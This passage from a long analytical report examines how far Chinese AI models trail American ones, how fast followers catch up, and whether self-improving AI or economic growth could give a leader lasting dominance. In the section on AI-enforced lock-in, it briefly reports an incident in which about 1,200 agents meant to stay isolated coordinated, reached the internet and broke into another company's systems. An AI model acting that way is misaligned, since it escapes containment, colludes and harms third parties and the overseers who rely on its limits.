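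K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September, after new releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. Later estimates of the gap in months are less detailed. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and companies' measures against distillation.

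### How long would Moonshot need to catch up?

A backward-looking gap compares the follower with the leader's past. Estimating catch-up time requires predicting how fast the follower will improve. scaling01 estimated when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, the strongest American model in the comparison, which Anthropic had made available in April 2026 through a restricted programme. If Moonshot stayed on its trend, it would do so on 23 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from early November to late February.

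The analyst reports this as a gap of 8.6 months, counted from the release of Mythos Preview in April. Moonshot's catch-up date is a little over five months after K3's announcement in July, almost the same as K3's backward-looking gap of about five months. The trend for China as a whole gives a later date, March 2027, nearly eight months after the announcement. K3 is therefore weak evidence that catching up takes longer than the backward-looking gap suggests.

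It also differs from the case in Gan's model, where the leader halts and the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. A trend line assumes that whatever drove Moonshot's past progress will continue, including the release of new American models it could learn from. If American companies stopped, Moonshot might fall below its trend.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar point. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and they divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research, among other channels. In Gan's model, the balance between the two made the difference between a catch-up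 time of six months and one of twelve. None of the measurements above shows what that balance is.

Unreleased models make the size of the lead more uncertain. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, so any lag behind it would be six weeks longer if measured from that date. scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July because they were unsure which releases the law would allow, and that K3 had caught up with a generation they had already moved beyond. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the true gap may not be larger. But a state that can direct its companies could use their private models in a crisis, and its rivals would have to guess how good those models were.

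### Abiri's criticism of the "durable lead assumption"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that governments are giving up AI safety rules for a lead they can't keep. He calls this trade the Regulation Sacrifice. It makes sense only if a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead, which he calls the durable lead assumption. Its supporters expect the leader to stay ahead because data centres are expensive, export controls keep advanced chips from rivals, and customers find it costly to switch once they have built a model into their products.

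Abiri's main evidence against them is how quickly the scores converged. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model's lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and received almost twelve times as much private investment that year.

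He attributes the convergence partly to the channels of diffusion described earlier and partly to falling costs. The price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in two years, so poorer competitors could soon afford performance that only the leader could afford before. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) likewise reports that analysts attribute the Chinese gains to efficiency as well as copying. Abiri concludes that AI advantages last for months rather than decades.

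The measurements in months support that conclusion. Since May 2024, Chinese developers have usually matched a given American model within a year. But the measurements don't support the stronger claim in Abiri's abstract that the performance gap "collapsed". His figures cover a period when China was catching up from its worst position, fourteen months behind GPT-4. They also exaggerate the change, since scores on a test like MMLU converge when both countries' models approach full marks. If the 2024 trend in percentages had continued, the gap would have disappeared, but it was still about eight months in CAISI's evaluation of May 2026, and K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index.

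A "durable" lead can also mean either keeping an advantage in a particular ability or staying in first place. American advantages in particular abilities have been short, but the United States has stayed first on Epoch's index since 2023 because its companies kept releasing better models. A government in that position should expect its rival to have today's best model, or its equal, within about a year, but it has less reason to expect the rival to overtake it.

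A follower may not need to catch up with the leader to punish a breach, as in the asteroid story. But if the follower has to defeat defences that the leader keeps improving with its newest models, a permanent seven-month gap might protect the leader indefinitely.

Abiri accepts that a short lead could justify the sacrifice if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI improves. scaling01 cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long.

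### What a gap between models leaves out

Benchmarks measure what one copy of a model can do, and usually take little account of how many copies a country can run. This is one reason scaling01 thinks even the longer estimates are probably too short. K3 needed more reasoning than its American rivals to reach similar answers, and a Chinese operator would have fewer and older chips to run it on. The American advantage in infrastructure is much larger than a few percent. Citing Stanford's Index, Caixin Global reports that the United States has 5,427 AI data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and that private AI investment there in 2025 was 23 times China's. It also reports that the advanced chips come entirely from factories in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could sharply reduce this advantage.

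China may be ahead in deployment. It installs the most robots of any country, according to Stanford's figures, and its factories can easily adopt cheap open-weight models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes diverging US and Chinese national strategies and links China's open models to its industrial strength. A country whose models are six months behind could still be first to use AI widely in manufacturing. That would matter a great deal in the asteroid story, because mining asteroids requires building rockets and mining machines.

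Military power is even harder to infer from these tests. The most relevant ones measure cybersecurity, and the evaluators disagree on the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. But according to scaling01, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 on the British institute's simulated networks, a gap of nearly seven months. None of these evaluations covers missile defence, drone swarms or tracking submarines.

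## Could an early lead grow until no rival can catch up?

A six-month lead could grow until no rival could catch up if being ahead also helped the leader advance faster. Researchers have described two ways this might happen. Better AI could speed up AI research, so the developer with the best models would also improve them fastest. AI could also speed up economic growth in a way that makes the largest economy grow fastest.

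### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in a review of the evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

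By one estimate, once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. This larger workforce would build better AI systems, which would enlarge the workforce again.

This loop speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual mathematics, in which A is the efficiency of the AI systems and L is the amount of research labour:

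1. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
2. Once AI does all the research, L equals the available compute, C, multiplied by A.
3. With C fixed, dA/dt is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β).
4. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

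Chan and colleagues express the same balance as a single number, r, which is above 1 when progress accelerates. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

Several things could stop a lead from growing that large. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if researchers' experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and expects the period of fastest growth to end when developers can't shorten it any further.

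Past progress in software may also have depended on scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that work better with more training compute. If so, a developer with a vast AI workforce but no new chips would have less to gain.

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching it. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI self-improvement starts to amplify itself when an improvement adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, not at any particular degree of intelligence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether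 this will happen.

If self-improvement does speed up AI progress, a six-month delay will leave a follower much further behind, as would a slow theft, because the leader will make more progress in the meantime. At ten times today's pace, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. Ord counts this among the dangers of self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

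A leader with more chips could also widen the gap as measured in months. In Ord's equations, the rate of progress at a given efficiency is proportional to C^λ, where C is compute. If λ is 0.5, a leader with eleven times the follower's compute (the ratio Anthropic cites for a world with tighter export controls) would progress about 3.3 times as fast from the same starting point.

### Can gradual progress produce a decisive advantage?

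Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader might not need a sudden explosion in AI progress to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, spread over many projects and countries but ten to a hundred times faster. He still put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

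Kokotajlo concluded from military history that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. No state ever had a 30-year lead over all its rivals, but if progress ran ten times faster, a three-year lead might be enough, and if it ran a hundred times faster, about four months might be.

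A common objection is that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would only have to keep its discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. He expected secrets to leak at about the same rate as now, because people would still be the ones leaking them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

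In 2021 he withdrew a key step of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, and therefore take three years to catch up. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rivals discover 1,000 a year and catch up in less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

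The correction greatly weakens the argument. Faster progress shortens the lead that a state needs, but if most discoveries are public, it also shortens the lead that the state has by about the same factor, so the state gets no closer to domination. The argument still works for a leader that makes a large part of the world's progress itself and keeps it secret. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead, but that lead would give it more power as progress sped up. Kokotajlo guessed that the argument would probably hold for a single company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

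The American lead over China, measured in months, has not grown since early 2024, so there is no sign yet that keeping advances secret has outweighed their spread to rivals. But the leading companies have become more secretive since Kokotajlo first wrote about this, and they have only begun to automate their research.

### When growth itself accelerates

In the economic version of the argument, the leader in AI could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, asks whether that growth could make everyone else's economy negligible.

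Under ordinary exponential growth it could not. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. AI that can replace human workers might change this, because a country could then spend its output on more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, and that labour would produce more output. A larger economy would therefore grow faster. (The essay concedes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.)

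Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. It describes an economy whose growth rate is k times its current size. Take k = 0.01, a leader that starts at size 2 and a follower that starts at size 1:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
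| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 51 |

At the start the leader grows by 2 percent per period and the follower by 1 percent. By t = 45 the rates are 20 percent and 1.8 percent. The formula gives the leader infinite output at t = 50, so it must stop describing any real economy before then.

The follower in this example is always 50 periods behind. It reaches the leader's starting size at t = 50, and at t = 95 it reaches the size the leader had at t = 45. As with two projects that hoard all their ideas, the leader's advantage in size becomes overwhelming while its lead in time stays the same.

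But if countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It considers such a share plausible for the United States, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

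No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes machines, materials and skills from many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to recreate what it used to import. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total and could then outgrow the others, and if output later doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon recover. A gradual separation would reduce output less. But the example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. A leader cut off from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, might lose more than a bloc that included ASML.

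Davidson finds diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, the most convincing objection. It partly explains why Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, helping a German manufacturer build better robots. Germany would then have both the robots and the factories that build the next generation.

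A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many such sales, although each one would make its own country richer. Forethought therefore concludes that the leader could probably do it, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The essay suggests that an American-led bloc might make this effort against authoritarian states, or a Chinese-led bloc against its rivals, or a small group that had seized control of the leading country. (Davidson also considers whether the members of a bloc would worry that some of them might later exclude the others.)

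Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep its technology from spreading more easily than Davidson expected. He argued that if the leader's economy ran at a hundred times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to dismantle a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He thought spying would also fail, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the important secrets and few or no humans would know them. Davidson accepted that spying would decline, but thought sales and publications had always spread more technology than spies. He also expected followers to copy faster by using good AI of their own or renting the leader's.

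So the dispute is largely about whether followers could use AI nearly as good as the leader's. American companies already give some countries more access than others. Anthropic, for example, has chosen not to sell Claude in China. If that continued, American technology would spread to allies much more easily than to China, so a bloc would be more likely to outgrow its rivals than a single country would be to outgrow everyone.

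A short lead in AI might still end before the leader had built enough factories and machines to outproduce the rest of the world. Davidson considers a single company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up with its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later thought that much faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first. A large country would start with much more capital, but its industry would also need to grow extremely fast to turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

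### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models self-improving AI, economic growth and diffusion together. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance on any timescale that matters.

The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, measures how good each side's AI is, the deployment gap, z, how widely each uses it, and the hardware gap, h, how much computing equipment each has to run it. All three are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. Each simulation gives the leader a head start in all three for between 3 and 24 months. The head start then fades, and the gaps change as follows:

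- The technology gap changes at the rate mx + bz. The number m is negative if diffusion wins and positive if AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using its AI.
- The deployment gap changes at the rate cx + nz. Better technology encourages wider use, at a strength c, while n is always negative, because the follower gradually adopts AI too. If deployment gets ahead of hardware, a penalty slows it down.
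- The hardware gap widens when the leader invests its extra income in chips and data centres, and otherwise shrinks.

When hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps close only if m + n is below zero and mn is greater than bc. The forces that close each gap separately must be stronger than the feedback between the gaps. If m is positive, mn is negative, so the second condition fails.

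In two of the report's illustrative cases, m is negative. In the first, m and n are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Because mn (0.0625) is larger than bc (0.005), the gaps close, eventually halving about every four years. In the second, m and n are both −0.2, but b and c are both 0.9. Because bc (0.81) is now larger than mn (0.04), the gaps initially widen even though technology diffuses quickly. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, because use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use.

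A hardware shortage slows the leader's growth, but it can also protect its lead. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, it can use more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. A follower with less income can't match that investment, even if it can copy the technology.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In half, investment responds quickly to productivity (fast capital), and in the other half it responds slowly. The table gives the share of simulations in which the gaps tended to close and the share in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get that far ahead.

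| Head start | Gaps close, fast / slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changed whether the gaps closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. In the remaining simulations, about 28 percent of the total, the gaps were widening in the model's technical sense but had not reached the hundredfold mark. After 20 years, the leader's income in these cases averaged only 1.3 times the follower's.

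Technology reinforced itself (m was positive) in 96 percent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. These took about ten years on average to reach it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title as the report, adds that some took only three years. When the lead grew through investment and deployment alone, the median was about 14.5 years.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for m. Sytsma drew values evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that technology reinforced itself in about 62 percent of the 4,000 simulations, or roughly 2,500. Of those, 1,942 (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. The 5 percent is the relevant result for someone who doubts that self-improving AI would outpace diffusion, and the 78 percent for someone who is confident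 that it would.

The top of the range, 0.50, rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from a recent estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automating AI research quadruples this rate, adding 4.2. Sytsma assumes that half of the software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives diffusion, which gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.50. If only a tenth survived, the top of the range would be 0.21, and technology would reinforce itself in 41 percent of the simulations instead of 62 percent.

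The model also leaves out some forces that might stop a lead from growing. In the model, catching up doesn't get proportionally easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, a gap that otherwise grows without limit could level off, though perhaps at a very large size. The model also has no wars, alliances or third countries, and its AI systems do what their owners want.

### What could the follower do once it was behind?

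Sytsma reran the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and investment. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of cases in which the response kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

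| Follower's response | Self-reinforcing technology | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology reinforced itself and 6.9 years if it didn't. Denial worked better when the follower started earlier. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if the follower began at the earliest point tested, but this share fell quickly if the follower waited while the gap grew.

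The poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend on how strong the follower's responses are assumed to be. Medium denial lowers m by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while m can be as high as 0.50, so in most of these cases the leader's research still speeds itself up after the follower responds. A follower that could halt the leader's AI research, by sabotage or treaty, would do much better than the results in the table.

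On the other hand, a real follower might be unable to carry out even the denial that the model allows. At present the leader, the United States, restricts the chips that the follower, China, can get. China has far less control over the American supply, and its most effective measure might be to blockade Taiwan's chip factories, which would risk a war. The 93 percent success rate also comes from only about 80 simulations.

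### Could a dominant leader make its position permanent?

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage doesn't amount to coercive dominance. North Korea's economy is hundreds of times smaller than the American one, yet its nuclear weapons still help deter an attack. Economic dominance might also end on its own. Forethought points out that a country that had outgrown the rest of the world would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that the others would then catch up unless the leader had already taken something they couldn't replace, such as the resources of the solar system.

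A leader that wanted to stay dominant indefinitely would also have to solve problems that have ended earlier regimes. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials and soldiers disobey, and later generations reinterpret the founders' instructions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could solve all of these problems.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution relying on AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They argued that it could preserve a detailed statement of its goals almost indefinitely by storing digital copies in many places and checking them for errors. The record could include AI systems that understand those goals and can apply them to situations the founders never imagined. Other AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers.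 If any of these began to drift from the original goals, the institution could compare them with stored copies and replace them.

This claim is about what would be technically possible, and it depends on two demanding conditions. The first is that developers can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, which they can't yet do. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

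The second condition is that no outside power is strong enough to destroy the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly considered an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers had set up together and given the means to defend itself. A single state with a temporary lead would first have to reach a comparable position, either by stopping its rivals' AI programmes or by growing so far ahead that they could not resist. If they caught up first, they could use the same technology to make their own governments just as durable.

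## How long do forecasters expect an AI lead to last?

Forecasters mostly expect the United States to stay ahead of China in AI for the next few years, usually by less than a year. Some extend a past trend, some work out what particular policies would lead to, and a few give a probability for a precisely worded event.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast is that the gap between US and Chinese models will stay about the same. It averaged seven months on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025, and expert estimates have also changed little. The security company Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn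 of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

The gap has stayed in this range while developers moved from chatbots to reasoning models and then to agents. That is decent evidence about the next year but much weaker evidence about 2030, because the record covers three years, only about five times the length of a seven-month gap, and Chinese developers had new American models to learn from throughout.

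A trend is also slow to reflect gradual changes in its causes. *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* (Chow, 2026) reports a University of Hong Kong scholar's view that China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could erode the American lead. Anthropic expects the shortage of chips to hold China back more than cheap energy helps it. Either view could be right about 2030 without any visible effect on the gap today.

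### Scenarios

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. The estimate appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, the group's August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

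The year is a judgment. The group also has a reason to welcome a long catch-up time, because it wants the United States to slow down, and that is less risky if China needs longer to catch up. The group argues that American companies could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead.

It adds that racing might shorten the lead. American companies are far from being able to keep out another state's spies, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after those companies built it. If the companies slowed down and spent the time improving their security, the United States might have a larger lead when superhuman AI arrived.

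Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes two possible outcomes. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China can't match the major American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the difference by using AI more widely in its economy and armed forces and selling cheap AI services abroad.

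Anthropic says the difference depends on what the US government does now. To secure the larger lead, the government would have to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese laboratories out of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. All of these measures would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic gives no probability for either outcome.

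A lead of 12 to 24 months would be unusual. The gap on Epoch's index has reached 14 months only once, after GPT-4. Gan's simpler equations can be used to check roughly what such a lead would take. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the follower's backward-looking gap settles at (1 − a/v)/δ months, where a is the follower's own research speed and δ is the rate of diffusion. In Gan's main example, the follower gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion and stays six months behind.

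Halving diffusion would eventually double that gap to 12 months, though after two years it would be about 11 months. The leader would have to cut diffusion by nearly 60 percent to reach 12 months within two years, and stop almost all of it to reach 24 months. Halving the follower's own research instead would lengthen the gap by less than a month.

That last result depends on the 80 percent assumption. If the follower's own research supplied half of its progress, halving that research would add three months. So the more Chinese laboratories innovate rather than copy, the more chip controls should matter relative to measures against distillation and theft.

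*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. It considers the choices the US and Chinese governments would face in four phases, in which both countries pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and finally both have it. This order implies that sole possession would be temporary, although CNAS warns that the phases could blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a follower can still catch up at that point.

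CNAS expects a smaller advantage from being first than Anthropic does. A country with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that the AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable. In his essay *The Myth of the AI Race*, the political scientist Colin Kahl likewise expects a lasting rivalry between two AI powers.

### Probabilities from forecasters and markets

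A probability is easier to check than a scenario because its question has a deadline and a stated test. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* and Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* combine the estimates of many forecasters. Sentinel is a small team that forecasts global risks. On Polymarket, people bet money on questions such as *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Orrery, a site that displays Polymarket's prices, tracked a similar bet with a June deadline.

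| Event | Probability and date of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model is in the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months | 24% (November 2024) | Probably yes, by February 2025 |
| A "frontier" Chinese model exists before 2027 | 81% | Yes |
| A Chinese model has the highest score on Chatbot Arena by 30 June 2026 | 2% (May 2026) | No |
| A Chinese company has the best model on Chatbot Arena by 31 December | 8% (May 2026) | Deadline not reached |
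| A Chinese model scores at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027 | 73% (later in 2026) | Deadline not reached |

The 8 percent chance of taking the lead is compatible with the 73 percent chance of matching Claude Fable 5, an American model that already led several rankings in mid-2026. Together, these forecasts suggest that a follower will probably reach the leader's present capability within a year but probably won't overtake the leader. Sentinel's forecast leaves roughly a one in four chance that the follower misses the deadline, which would put it about nine months or more behind Fable 5.

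Sentinel's forecast looks cautious compared with the trend. Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 in July. If Chinese models gained 14 points a year, as the leading American models have, one would reach 160 between September and the end of 2026, allowing for the uncertainty in K3's score. The forecasters may have expected chip shortages and the new defences against distillation to slow Chinese progress, or allowed for a delay before the next big release.

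In April, Sentinel had also asked when an open-source model would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which had just been released. Its forecasters' average estimate was 15 December 2026, eight months after the release and close to the date scaling01 later got by extending Moonshot's trend. But their 90 percent range ran from May 2026 to May 2028. A government planning around an eight-month lead would therefore have to allow for a lead as short as about six weeks or as long as two years.

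The betting prices deserve less weight, although both markets imply about the same chance, a little over 1 percent a month, that a Chinese model takes first place. Only a few thousand dollars were staked on the December question, and at prices this low, a trader who thinks the true chance is 4 percent rather than 8 can earn very little by correcting the price.

Chatbot Arena is also a poor measure of national power. FutureSearch noted in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 led it with 1,507 points, while the best explicitly open-weight model had 1,471 and ranked about 27th. The scores are so close that a small improvement can move a model up twenty places, and a Chinese company's model could take first place without matching American AI in research or weapons design.

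The Metaculus result depends heavily on the meaning of "frontier". According to Metaculus, a "frontier" Chinese model arrived before 2027, but every model at the frontier of Epoch's index has been American. Someone who saw only the Metaculus headline might conclude that China had taken the lead.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly followers would improve. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, but a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 after 14 months. One forecasting crowd gave a Chinese model a 24 percent chance of reaching Chatbot Arena's top three within a year, and it probably happened within about three months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. The outcome of the Chatbot Arena forecast is mild evidence that the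 crowd was too confident in the American lead, though one event can't show that 24 percent was wrong.

Some forecasters have also been too quick to predict that China would take the lead. The 2025 edition of State of AI, an annual industry report, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major leaderboard. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that by mid-2026 none had taken and held first place on Chatbot Arena, and describes the remaining gap as about one release cycle. That gap may not close in one cycle, because the leaders also release new models, as K3's fall down Artificial Analysis's index showed.

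(Stanford's report also says that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". This is hard to reconcile with State of AI's account, unless Stanford counts near-ties.)

In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic made a much stronger prediction, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later rounds. It is too early to judge this fully, because the claim concerns models that come after 2026, but the leading companies have not pulled away from each other. In mid-2026, FutureSearch found OpenAI's best model one point behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index. By May 2026, Anthropic was warning that Chinese laboratories could be almost level by 2028. Anthropic had reason to describe an early lead as permanent when it was asking investors for money in 2023, and to describe the lead as fragile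 when it was asking Washington for help in 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness have a mixed record. He expected Western laboratories to be well ahead by default, with algorithms worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought China would steal those algorithms and catch up unless the laboratories improved their security very soon. China has stayed close behind, and the best public evidence of how it did so concerns distillation rather than stolen algorithms.

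He was further off on chips. He saw a very reasonable chance that China could make good AI chips at scale within a few years, and expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. So far, chips have limited China more than electricity has. China has plenty of electricity, but its main chipmaker, Huawei, is on course to produce chips with only a small fraction of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The few years he allowed have not yet passed, but that fraction is projected to be even smaller in 2027.

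Recorded Future's forecast has held up best so far. The company judged that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in a lasting way by 2030, but that Chinese models might do better at times and in certain sectors. The forecast was also easier to get right, since it allowed for almost anything short of a lasting Chinese lead.

### The same gap in months can mean a growing gap in capability

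Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute between people who expect rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly and people who expect copying to become slower and more expensive. Forecasters who agree that China will stay six months behind can still disagree about how much power that lead will give, because AI progress may speed up.

For example, Gan's fuller model follows AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering (0 on the scale below) to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field (100). Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and because better AI makes research faster. At 100, research runs ten times as fast as it would at 0 with the same compute. In the model, AI reaches 50 after 15 months and 100 after 18.

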